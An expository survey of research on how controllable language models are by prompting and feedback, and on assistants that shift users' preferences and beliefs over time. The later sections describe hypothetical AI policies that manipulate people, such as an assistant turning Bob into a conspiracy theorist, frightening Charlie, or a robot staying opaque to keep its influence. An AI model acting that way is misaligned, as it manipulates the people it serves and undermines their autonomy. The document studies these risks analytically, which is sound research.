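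Formal models also need a rule for outputs that occur only by chance. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) notes that a well-trained language model can produce any meaningful sentence with some probability above zero, so it calls a language model controllable only if the user can get the meaning she wants almost surely. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) looked for prompts that would force a particular next token. For Wikipedia passages, prompts of at most ten tokens could produce the correct next token more than 97% of the time.

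Cheng and colleagues draw prompts at random from a distribution they choose, rather than searching for the best prompt, and ignore any bin that comes up with probability below p. If requests are spread evenly over ten bins and the assistant's output always falls in the requested bin, each bin comes up 10% of the time. Setting p at 0.05 therefore allows for some outputs that miss the requested bin.

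### How many dialogues the test needs

The first of their two bounds gives the number of dialogues, m, to run from a single opening. If a bin has probability p or more, m independent dialogues all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one such bin is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ_R, we need

m ≥ ln(δ_R / N) / ln(1 − p)

and at least N dialogues in any case. With ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.05, this gives 104 dialogues. In a check on one small model, about 40 were enough, so the bound was cautious by a factor of roughly 2.5.

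The second bound gives the number of openings, k. The procedure estimates the reachable set of each opening and keeps only the bins that appear in all of them. If fewer than a share 1 − α of openings can reach a bin, the bin survives k random openings with probability below (1 − α)^k. Let a bin's weight be the share of openings that can reach it. To keep the weight of wrongly included bins below ε, with confidence 1 − δ_C, we need

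k ≥ ln(ε δ_C) / ln(1 − α)

With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, that is 57 openings.

The overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k, with k = 57, because all 57 reachable sets have to be right. At δ_R = 0.05, it is only about 5%. Lowering δ_R to 0.001 raises it to about 90% and requires 180 dialogues per opening, or 10,260 for all 57. Raising it from 90% to 95% takes only about 2,000 more dialogues if δ_C and δ_R are chosen well, because both appear inside logarithms in the formula for the number of dialogues.

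Measuring several properties at once takes many more dialogues. Four properties with ten bins each make 10,000 combinations, and even a perfectly obedient assistant would produce each combination only once in 10,000 random requests, on average. With p set to 1/10,000 and δ_R still at 0.001, each opening needs about 161,000 dialogues, and 57 openings need more than nine million. Fewer dialogues are needed if the properties are correlated.

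The procedure doesn't quite match the definition of the controllable set, and it can err in both directions. A bin that 95% of openings can reach belongs in the set at α = 0.1, but the chance that all 57 openings can reach it is only about 5%, and a single failure can make it look uncontrollable. A bin that comes up in 4% of dialogues falls below p, but the chance that it comes up at least once in 180 dialogues is over 99.9%, so it can look controllable.

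### Small models and a formality score

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, to write a story with a given percentage of formality. If the story missed the target, the model received an automatic message with the requested score, the actual score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. The dialogue ran for up to five turns. The models have only 3 or 4 billion parameters each, far fewer than the frontier models of late 2026.

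Without examples, none of the three models was controllable over the whole range within five turns, and all of them leaned towards formal text. When the first prompt included five sample stories with their scores, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached every bin by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. For Qwen and Gemma, one turn with examples covered more of the range than five turns of feedback without them, but for SmolLM the feedback helped more. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) found a similar lean in nine models, which scored 99.2% on average when prompted for a formal style and 41.5% for an informal one.

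The effect of the examples shows that whether a model counts as "uncontrollable" depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that each end of the formality scale could be reached with some prompt. Their guarantees cover only the distribution of prompts they sampled, which was one template with a random number in it, whereas a user can type anything. The review *When control meets large language models* (2026) lists formal guarantees for prompting among topics for future research.

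Even with exact feedback, the models often overshot the target from one turn to the next, though some dialogues converged. When asked for 25.65% formality, Qwen3-4B first wrote a sentence that scored 12.27%, then one that scored 25.24%. When asked for 96.31%, it wrote sentences that scored 99.72%, 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%, and on its fifth attempt it repeated its second sentence word for word. This dialogue still counts as reaching the target because the tolerance was ten percentage points.

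Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompted without examples, coverage of the formality scale rose steadily with size. Accuracy improved most between the smallest sizes and then leveled off. The 14-billion-parameter model's scores rose and fell with the requested formality but still missed it by about 0.25 on average. An assistant that ignored the requests and always wrote text with a score of 0.5 would have about the same average error, and one that chose scores at random would have an average error of 1/3.

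Success on one property didn't predict success on another. When given examples and asked for a sentence with a certain average word length, Gemma3-4B could reach 61% of the range, while Qwen3-4B could reach only 7% and tended to fall back on stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. Yet of the three models, only Qwen3-4B could give an odd or an even number on request from every opening.

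Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by about 3.5 objects, although its counts rose fairly consistently with the number requested. When the prompt specified where to put an object, the models tended to put it in the center.

Two image generators produced images across the entire range of color saturation, from 0% to 100%, so they met the definition of full controllability. But the correlation between the saturation requested and the saturation produced was below 0.1. A generator that ignored the prompt and picked a saturation at random would also meet the definition, so covering the full range is weak evidence of control unless the outputs also follow the requests.

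### Stronger models

Later experiments suggest that the strongest models have largely overcome these failures when a program can check the result. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with strict requirements, such as an exact word count, certain words in certain positions, or a fixed number of sentences. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times.

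| Model | Exact length | All three kinds of task, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.1% | 32.4% |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B did better than a Qwen model four times as large. Differences in the first drafts don't explain them either. When Llama and a competitor revised the same drafts towards an exact length, Llama's success rate was at least 42 percentage points higher in every comparison.

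The researchers also measured how each model responded to requests to add or remove a set number of words. Qwen3 32B could remove too many words when asked to cut and add too few when asked to expand. Another Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when asked for any change between removing 10 words and adding 20. In failed dialogues, the model often returned to an earlier draft, as Qwen3-4B did with its formal sentence. Poor counting may be part of the problem. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that three small models estimated the length of their own output less accurately as it grew, and that the Qwen models with better estimates also controlled length better.

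Which outputs a user can reach depends on the software around the model as well as the model, because a program can compensate for a model's weaknesses by measuring the text. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) requested passages at a given reading level, measured by averaging four standard formulas based on features such as sentence length. A single prompt hit the target 21% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. In a second setup, a program measured an existing passage, told the model whether to change words, sentences or both, and kept an edit only if it brought the score closer to the target and preserved most of the names, numbers and keywords. This reached the target in 92.5% to 98.8% of cases, after an average of two or fewer rounds of edits. The two setups started from different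 texts, but the two models tested in both improved in the same way.

These tests score only the properties in the request. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) also measured unwanted changes to other properties. They scored texts from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, and then requested rewrites. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the scores the user wanted and the rewrite's scores.

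Suppose she wants a text 0.4 harder to read with everything else unchanged, and the rewrite is 0.2 harder and 0.15 more formal. The steering error is √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

- **Miscalibration** is the error in the direction she asked for, divided by the size of her request: 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.
- **Orthogonality** is the share of the movement that went in a direction she didn't ask for: 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6.

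On this test GPT-4.1 had a median steering error of 0.43, compared with 0.77 for random scores. Larger models in the Llama family were better calibrated but still had large side effects. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest side effects of any model on the first attempt, with a median orthogonality of 0.72. When asked only to make a text harder to read, it also made the text more formal. Its median error was 0.54 for requests that went against this link, such as "harder to read but less formal", and 0.40 for requests that went along with it. So a user may be able to get each property separately but still have trouble getting both together.

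Llama 3.1 8B was able to produce better rewrites, since the best of its four attempts beat a single attempt by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the median error by at most 0.031. Training the small model directly on steering error worked better. With only reading difficulty and formality to control, training reduced its average error from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 attempts before training. Its average orthogonality, which measures side effects, didn't improve (0.147 before and 0.160 after), partly because the untrained model had avoided side effects 13% of the time by copying the original text unchanged.

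The models in that study are now old, and nobody has repeated the formality experiment on the best models of late 2026. Jiang and colleagues' results make it likely that such models would do much better than the 4-billion-parameter ones, at least with exact feedback. It is less certain how well they would handle requests that are harder to quantify. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control over features such as personality and language style got worse as the request became more specific, though it tested only single prompts.

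### Reachable outputs can be hard to find

An output is reachable if some sequence of prompts produces it, but a user who wants that output still has to find the sequence.

Let V(y; θ) be the value of an output y to a person with hidden preference θ. The best she could get from an opening s₀ is

V*(s₀; θ) = max V(y; θ), over every output y that some prompts can produce from s₀

If she ends up with the output ŷ, her shortfall from the best imaginable output, y°, splits into two parts:

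V(y°; θ) − V(ŷ; θ) = [V(y°; θ) − V*(s₀; θ)] + [V*(s₀; θ) − V(ŷ; θ)]

Suppose a user wants an assistant to write a letter. The ideal letter is worth 10 to her, the best that any prompt could produce is worth 8, and she gives up with one worth 5. The assistant's limits account for 2 of the 5 missing points, and her difficulty in steering it accounts for the other 3. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) introduced a similar split in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, but they considered everything the model can generate rather than only what prompts can reach. They call the two parts the producibility gap and the steerability gap.

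To measure the second gap, they showed each participant an image that a model had generated and gave her five attempts to reproduce it by prompting the same model. The model had already produced the image, so any shortfall came from steering. Across ten image generators and 277 participants, other people rated 60% of the attempts as unsatisfactory. The fifth image was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

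Much of the participants' progress may have been luck. A language model rewrote each participant's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the images. The best of these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the participants' improvement when the model had as many attempts as the participants, and 87% when it had 20.

A smaller test with five language models used news headlines. Participants saw an original headline and a rewritten one, and had to get the model to turn the first into the second. They couldn't use words that appeared only in the target, because a model can produce almost any text by repeating what the user dictates. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt was better than the first only about half the time.

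A larger reachable set never lowers V*, but it can make steering harder. When Vafa and colleagues restricted an image generator to fewer random starting patterns, people came closer to their targets, though the model could produce fewer different images. In the extreme case, an assistant that always wrote the same letter would have no steerability gap.

Changing the kind of input can help without shrinking the set of possible outputs. In another experiment with 500 participants, some people chose between the current image and two variations of it instead of rewriting their prompt. This more than doubled the average improvement after the researchers trained the system to suggest useful variations. The reason may be that people can recognize what they want more easily than they can describe it.

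The system made those variations by changing numbers inside the image generator, which a user can't do by typing. Developers can similarly alter a language model's internal activity while it runs. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under practical assumptions, almost no internal state produced this way could have come from a prompt. A user might still get the same text by prompting, since two different internal states can produce the same words.

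### A measured property is not what the person values

The reachable sets in the experiments contain measured values, such as length, while V* depends on whole outputs. If 100 words is a reachable length, the user can get some letter of that length, but it might be useless. The reachable lengths would determine V* only if she cared about nothing except length, and even then V* would depend on which lengths she preferred. If an assistant can write letters of 100 to 400 words, a user who wants 150 words can get exactly that, but one who wants 50 can't.

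Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. Their program adjusted the same reading-level score that they used to judge success, so the high success rate shows that the program could control the score, but not whether readers found the passages easier. Their content check also catches only deletions. An edited letter could keep every name, number and keyword but say that the client won't receive a refund when the original said he would.

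A user with a hidden preference usually can't give the exact feedback that these experiments supplied. The program in Jiang and colleagues' study could report that a draft was 14 words too long, but a person who dislikes a draft may know only that it feels cold. The assistant then has to work out what would change that, which raises the same difficulties as inferring θ. An ordinary user would therefore probably see lower success rates from the best models than these experiments reported.

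### A mental model that allows full control

*State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) starts instead with what the operator needs to know about the machine. It describes both the machine and the operator's mental model of it as states with labeled transitions between them. A transition can be a command from the operator, a response she can observe, or an internal step she can't.

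The mental model allows full control if two conditions hold after every sequence of commands and responses that can occur:

- the commands possible on the machine are exactly those that her mental model says are possible
- the responses the machine can give are all among those that her mental model says might happen

The user's expectations must include every response the AI gives, but they can also include responses it never gives. The conditions don't cover whether she can reach her goal.

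For some machines, no mental model based on what the user has seen can list the right commands. Suppose an assistant sends a letter on the command "send" only if the user approved the draft within the past hour, and the screen shows no timer. After the same visible history, "send" sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. Showing the time remaining would fix this. Hidden steps do no harm as long as they don't affect what the user can do next.

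When a full-control model exists, algorithms can find the smallest one by merging states that the operator can treat alike. Designers can then use this smallest model to write a manual. Combéfis and colleagues applied their methods to a prototype autopilot from NASA, but the complete autopilot was too large for their techniques.

An ordinary chatbot meets both conditions too easily. The user can type anything at any time, so her mental model is always right about which commands are available, and if she believes that any text might come back, no reply can be inconsistent with what she expects. She has full control by this definition even though she can't predict any reply. The conditions are more useful for an assistant that acts through other software, where permissions expire and some commands work only in certain modes.

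### Putting the person inside the system

Cheng and colleagues' dialogue process leaves out what the person thinks. Bajcsy and Fisac describe a combined state that includes her beliefs and intents, which change from turn to turn in response to the assistant's outputs, her own actions and whatever else she observes. A reachable set shows whether some input leads to an output she wants, while Bajcsy and Fisac ask whether the assistant can avoid serious harm no matter what she does next.

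They define a failure set, which contains the states that violate one of the person's critical needs, such as being injured or financially ruined. They also set bounds on her behavior, since no assistant could protect someone who might do literally anything. A state is safe if the assistant has some policy that keeps the interaction out of the failure set at every later turn, for all behavior within the bounds. Let ℓ(z) be a safety margin that is negative when state z is a failure. The value of a state is then

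W(z₀) = max over the assistant's policies, min over the person's allowed behavior, min over turns t, of ℓ(zₜ)

and the state is safe if W(z₀) is at least 0. This treats the interaction as a game against an opponent who makes the worst allowed choice at every turn.

In one example, a child who is home alone wants to make popcorn in a microwave. If the assistant says "take a bowl", nothing has gone wrong yet, but the child may take a metal one and start a fire in a later turn. If the assistant says to take a microwave-safe bowl, and the bounds assume that the child follows clear instructions, the worst case is harmless. If the bounds also allow the child to ignore instructions, that advice is no longer enough. Refusing to answer may not be safe either, because the child could go ahead without advice.

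Always following the safest policy would make the assistant overcautious, so Bajcsy and Fisac propose a filter. The filter allows the assistant's normal action if a backup policy could still keep the person safe afterward. Otherwise, it replaces the action with a safe one. They prove that an interaction starting in a safe state stays out of the failure set if the filter predicts correctly and the person stays within the bounds. The failure set in this theorem is the assistant's own estimate, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the assistant can't recognize.

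At the time, engineers had built such filters only for physical systems, such as vehicles, whose state is a few positions and speeds governed by known laws. A chatbot's filter would also have to predict how each reply changes what the person believes and intends to do, and no comparable law describes those changes.

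## When the interaction changes the person

Most of the models so far hold θ fixed. This is reasonable for one letter, but less so for an assistant that someone consults every day for years.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and tells it to refuse any future request for fast food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. An assistant that knew both preferences perfectly would still have to decide which one to act on. The decision is harder if its own soothing remarks about her health helped change her mind.

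### A preference that the assistant can move

Carroll and colleagues use Alice to introduce the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. The model has a family of reward functions R_θ, one for each θ, and its transition rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next θ as well as the next state. Here θ covers more than a preference. It includes anything in the person's mind that affects how she rates an outcome, such as her beliefs and her mood. The model assumes that the assistant knows every θ and how θ moves, so any difficulty that remains isn't one of inference.

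In the main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the assistant leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state on the next turn. Each version of Bob rates the two actions differently:

| Action | Natural Bob | Conspiracist Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Leave him alone | +10 | −100 |

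Over ten turns, natural Bob rates a policy of always leaving him alone at +100 and a policy of always showing him conspiracies at −1,000. Conspiracist Bob rates them at −1,000 and +1,000, respectively. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if, as in this example, no policy is best under every θ the person could come to have.

One natural answer is to judge each turn by the preferences Bob has at that turn. If the assistant shows him conspiracies for H turns, he hates the first turn and enjoys the rest, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1). Leaving him alone scores 10H. Showing him conspiracies gives the higher total once there are at least three turns (100 versus 30 at three), so the best policy over any such horizon is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time optimize something close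 to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Judging every turn by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, the best policy by that standard is to keep him one. If he drifted back to his natural state by chance, the assistant would convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because a conspiracist Bob would repeat that he likes conspiracies.

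### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose which preferences count.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge each turn | What happens to natural Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that turn | Converted, if the horizon exceeds two turns | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converted, even with a horizon of one | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
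| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone | Lock-in, and later versions of her may be miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the assistant | Left alone | The assistant can't help her develop beyond that path, and may still push her off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that turn, but the assistant must not alter how they evolve | Left alone | Often little is allowed except doing nothing |
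| Myopic reward | The person's at that turn, planning one turn ahead | Left alone | Delayed harm goes unnoticed, and the assistant is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One θ that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Someone has to decide which θ is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every θ she could have | Left alone | Doing nothing is often the only policy that qualifies |

Final reward matters because Carroll and colleagues see standard reinforcement learning from human feedback as similar to it. Raters judge a reply after reading it, so one that wins them over scores well regardless of how it did so. Bob, for example, values a single turn of conspiracies at −100 before seeing them and +100 afterwards.

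An assistant that serves the initial preferences can still change the person. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. He therefore drinks one, and he rates his situation at −1. By making him anxious about dehydration, the assistant can persuade him to aim for three, so that he drinks two. The original Charlie would rate that at 0, but the anxious Charlie rates it at −5. Initial reward still favors the persuasion, because it is calculated only from the original Charlie's ratings.

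ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".) A policy qualifies only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

E[Σ R_θ | policy] ≥ E[Σ R_θ | doing nothing], for every reachable θ

Among the policies that qualify, the assistant must choose one that can't be made better for one version of the person without becoming worse for another. In Bob's case, each turn of conspiracies leaves his natural self 110 worse off than being left alone would, so only inaction qualifies.

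Frightening Charlie is acceptable even under this rule. Each version of him would rather drink two units than one, and the rule compares the two outcomes using only one version's preferences at a time, so it doesn't account for his drop from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues describe this case as hard to judge.

### Why a larger state doesn't settle it

We can make θ part of the state and write a single reward function R(s, θ, a), but this doesn't settle which objective the function should represent. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen an objective, an ordinary MDP can represent it, if necessary by putting the whole history into the state.

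But when Bob's θ changes during a turn, the modeler still has to choose first whether the old θ, the new one or some other θ sets the reward for that turn. The most obvious choice is the current θ, which gives real-time reward, the objective under which the AI converts him.

A more complex formula wouldn't necessarily help either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. A digital trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want this while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of the nudges and wants more. The numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that Bob's assistant should leave him alone, but a rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. Adding detail to the model could separate them, but the designer would have to know which details matter morally.

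### How far ahead the assistant plans

Bob is safe at horizons of one or two turns, which suggests that a short horizon is a simple safeguard. Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons are dangerous in a broader class of cases. Suppose the person has two possible preferences, the change between them is irreversible, and nothing in the model is random. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an assistant that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

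Clickbait earns more reward on the current turn but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations, so an assistant that looks one turn ahead always serves it, while one with a longer horizon does not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. In one constructed example, influence is impossible at a horizon of 1, possible but suboptimal from 2 to 5, optimal from 6 to 15, and suboptimal again from 16 onwards. No single horizon is safe for every kind of influence, and lengthening the horizon to remove clickbait could make it worthwhile for the assistant to build a habit in the user.

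All of this depends on how influence is defined. For Carroll and colleagues, a policy influences the person if her θ evolves differently than it would have if the assistant had done nothing. This definition is clear enough for a trainer that can stay silent. But a news feed has to put some story first, and any story may affect the reader, so the designer has to choose a baseline more or less arbitrarily.

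### Recommenders and their viewers

To predict such effects, a modeler needs an equation for how people change. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong et al., 2025) surveys attempts to write one, mostly for recommender systems. In the paper's general model, the AI system and each user have their own state, transition rule and observation rule, and the output of each is input to the other.

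Their introductory example is a viewer whose attention m rises and falls with the quality q of the videos she gets:

mₜ₊₁ = 0.5 mₜ + qₜ, and watch time = qₜ mₜ

If quality stays at 1, her attention settles at 2 and she watches for 2 units of time. Suppose the platform then permanently halves the quality.

| Round after the change | Attention | Watch time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
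| 3 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| Eventually | 1 | 0.5 |

Watch time halves immediately and eventually falls to a quarter of its original level. A platform that tested the change for only one round would measure a loss of 1 unit, but the lasting loss is 1.5. If it also assumed that viewers never change, it would attribute the rest of the decline to the videos.

Preferences can follow the same kind of rule. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which θ is how much the player likes delivering onions, from 0 to 1, and 1 − θ is how much she likes delivering plates. Doing a task makes her like it more, so delivering an onion moves θ to (1 + θ)/2 and delivering a plate moves it to θ/2. If she starts at 0 and delivers three onions, θ rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. Delivering a plate then lowers it to about 0.44. The order of tasks also matters. Starting from 0, an onion followed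 by a plate leaves θ at 0.25, while a plate followed by an onion leaves it at 0.5.

Every soup needs three onions and one plate, so a player who makes all the deliveries gets 3θ + (1 − θ) = 1 + 2θ enjoyment per soup, where θ is how much she likes onions and 1 − θ is how much she likes plates. The total is 1 if she only likes plates and 3 if she only likes onions. A robot teammate that maximizes her current enjoyment therefore has a reason to block the plates until she learns to prefer onions.

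The cooking rule is invented, and the rules in the recommender literature are often not much better supported. Dean and colleagues found some models in which people drift towards whatever the system recommends, and others in which they drift away, get bored, grow loyal or change with the seasons. Most of this work tries to anticipate or prevent harm, and much less measures what real users do. One study that Dean and colleagues cite tested the usual assumption that a user's enjoyment of an option stays fixed, and found that it doesn't.

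Carroll and colleagues sketch how to estimate the dynamics. Researchers would group people who are in the same mental state, learn one reward function for each group, and then follow people over time to see how they move between groups. This requires that people in the same state share preferences and that someone can observe which state each person is in. If nobody can, researchers have to infer θ from behavior, which can be impossible even when θ is constant.

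### Drivers who stop yielding

Robotics has better data on how people adapt, because researchers can put the same person through the same encounter many times. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) calls a robot's policy influential if it makes the person behave differently and earns the robot more reward than its original policy did, whether or not the person benefits.

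One study tested a standard method in which an autonomous car assumes that the human driver will always respond to it in her own interest. The car earned reward for slowing the human down, while participants earned points for making progress. Each participant met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. At first the car could make people yield. By the end, the 45 online participants chose to pass it significantly more often, and the 10 who drove a simulator in person got significantly further along the road. The exception was the online roundabout, where people had rarely yielded from the start.

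The in-person drivers had practiced alone until they reached expert scores, so improved driving skill probably doesn't explain the change. They had learned what the car would do. Sagheb and colleagues therefore replace the fixed driver with one who has a strategy z, which sets her next action, and long-term dynamics, which change more slowly and determine how z responds to the robot. The robot treats both as hidden and learns about them during the interaction. In later studies with 11 and 20 people, robots that planned this way maintained their influence better than earlier methods did across more than 25 encounters.

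Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, give the slow part a definite meaning. It is the driver's belief b that the car will give way, from 0 to 1. Leaving out noise, the two parts move like this:

bₜ₊₁ = 0.75 bₜ + 0.25 eₜ

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + 0.5 (z*(b) − zₜ)

where e is 1 when the car's latest movement looks like giving way and 0 when it looks assertive, and z* is the strategy that suits the belief. A driver who is certain that the car will give way and then sees four assertive movements goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32. Her strategy moves faster. In four steps it would close 94% of the gap to a fixed target.

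Earlier methods kept their influence by making the car hard to predict. Mun and colleagues compared an unpredictable car, a predictable and accommodating car, and a car that switched between the two styles. The switching car became unpredictable when it had succeeded in fewer than 60% of its recent merges or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield. Thirty people drove against each version 20 times and rated it on a seven-point scale.

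| Median rating | Predictable | Switching | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People exploited the predictable car more and more. The switching car limited this about as well as the unpredictable one, and people trusted it somewhat more, but it still made them tense. In simulation, a car that was assertive but predictable did no better than the accommodating one. Mun and colleagues conclude that predictability matters more than assertiveness. The simulated result is weak evidence about people, because they had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when unsure of the car and aggressive when sure of it.

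In these results, a driver who works out the car's policy can get past it, so the car keeps its influence by preventing her from working it out. A chatbot that aimed to influence people over months would have the same reason to be opaque.

### What an interaction leaves behind

A robot's designers can measure influence by whether the other driver yields. For most assistants, the more important effects are on what people do when the assistant isn't there. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, propose to measure the "residual human state", a list of things such as competence, reliance and bias that a person carries forward. Let X(Γ; τ) be her state at time τ after a history of interactions Γ, and let Γᶜ be some other history that she might have had. The residual effect is

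ΔX(τ) = X(Γ; τ) − X(Γᶜ; τ)

Nobody can live through both histories, so researchers compare the averages of two groups. The alternative history may also include AI, but in a different form.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues apply this to four earlier experiments. In the first, by Vicente and colleagues, some of 86 medical students trained with an AI that was reliable except on one type of case, which it always got wrong. Working alone afterwards, these students got 26% of such cases wrong, against 1% for students who had trained without AI. Their answers also followed the AI's bias on 76% of new ambiguous cases, against 39%. On other cases they made slightly fewer errors than the comparison group (about 0% against 2%), so no single score describes the AI's lasting effect.

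The second experiment, with 289 medical students, varied how the AI gave advice. When the students later worked without AI, those who had received feedback after every case were right on 56% of cases that depended on a rule nobody had told them. Students who had received only advice were right on 48%, and those who had also seen the AI's confidence were right on 46%.

The third study compared 44 high school mathematics classrooms. On a scale from 0 to 1, practice scores rose by 0.14 with ordinary GPT-4-style help and by 0.36 with a version designed as a tutor. On an exam without AI a few minutes later, the group given ordinary help scored 0.05 below the control group, and the tutored group matched it. The original paper reported the lower score as a harm. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues recalculated the uncertainty to allow for the small number of classrooms and got a range for the difference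 of −0.12 to +0.02, which includes zero. We can be confident in the practice gains, but we can infer almost nothing from them about exam performance.

The last experiment followed 375 people who held a strong misconception about psychology. Some discussed it with an AI that tried to correct it, some talked to an AI about something neutral, and the rest read a textbook passage. On a 100-point scale, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower after the corrective dialogue than after the neutral one, and 20.8 points lower two months later. Most of this narrowing came from the neutral group, whose belief fell by 9.8 points without any correction, while the corrected group's belief rose by only 6.0. Part of the neutral group's fall may be a statistical artifact, since the researchers had selected each person's most strongly held misconception, and more people had dropped out of that group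 by then. The AI's advantage over the textbook was 9.8 points at first and 8.2 after two months, which was not a detectable change.

### A new preference, a new belief or a new way of asking

The tasks in these experiments had right answers, which makes change easier to interpret. With preferences, the same change in behavior can have several causes. Suppose a user who mostly asked for brief letters now mostly asks for detailed ones. Let a brief letter be worth 2 to her and a detailed one p × v, where p is her belief that the client will read the details and v is the letter's value to her if he does. At first p is 0.25 and v is 4, so a detailed letter is worth 1, and at β = 1 she asks for one 27% of the time. Later she asks for one 73% of the time, so its value must have risen to 3.

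- **A changed belief.** She now thinks that clients usually read the details, so p is 0.75 and v is still 4.
- **A changed preference.** She cares more about informing clients, so v is 12 and p is still 0.25.
- **A better way of asking.** Her p and v are the same, but she has learned to add "one page, with headings". The assistant used to ramble, and the letters she gets now are worth 3.

Her requests for one kind of letter or the other can't separate these explanations, however many the assistant records, but two experiments could. In the first, she compares finished letters from the early days. If she still prefers the brief ones as often as before, the change was in her way of asking. In the second, she sees convincing evidence that half of all clients read the details. If her belief had changed, a detailed letter is now worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 to her, and she should pick it half the time. If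 her preference had changed, a detailed letter is now worth 6, and she should pick it 98% of the time.

In real cases, someone can change in all three ways at once, and the tests themselves may affect her. Kanwal and Tran note that people judge the same medical treatment differently depending on whether they hear how many patients survive or how many die. The evidence about clients could shift v as well as p if it made her think about clients more.

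The studies above had similar problems. In the second medical experiment, the correct answer to every case with the hidden rule was "positive". Students who had received feedback may have learned the rule, or they may have just become more likely to answer "positive". Their accuracy on cases with familiar rules was lower than the other groups' (74% against 78% and 80%), which fits the second explanation. Some cases where the tempting answer was wrong would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

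Mun and colleagues state that a driver's actions don't determine what she believes, because her belief affects her driving only through her strategy. To check their estimates against human drivers, they had to reconstruct the "true" beliefs using the same assumed links between belief, strategy and movement that their method uses. The close match between the estimates and these reconstructions shows that the method is consistent with those assumptions, but it provides much less evidence about what people were thinking.

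Carroll and colleagues expect that reward learning will keep mixing preferences with moods, biases and beliefs. They doubt that a person's reward should count as changed just because her beliefs changed, or because she ate breakfast and no longer wants it. But separating out beliefs also involves a value judgment. The designer would probably want to rate outcomes by what the person would think if she knew the facts, since otherwise the assistant could raise its score by deceiving her.

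### When changing someone is legitimate

People often want others to change them. Carroll and colleagues point to tutoring programs and therapy chatbots, whose main purpose is to influence people. Kanwal and Tran add schools that aim to teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns against smoking. They also mention feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality has already shaped what people want from work or care. On that view, an assistant that preserves existing preferences isn't neutral, because it also preserves the effects of whatever formed them.

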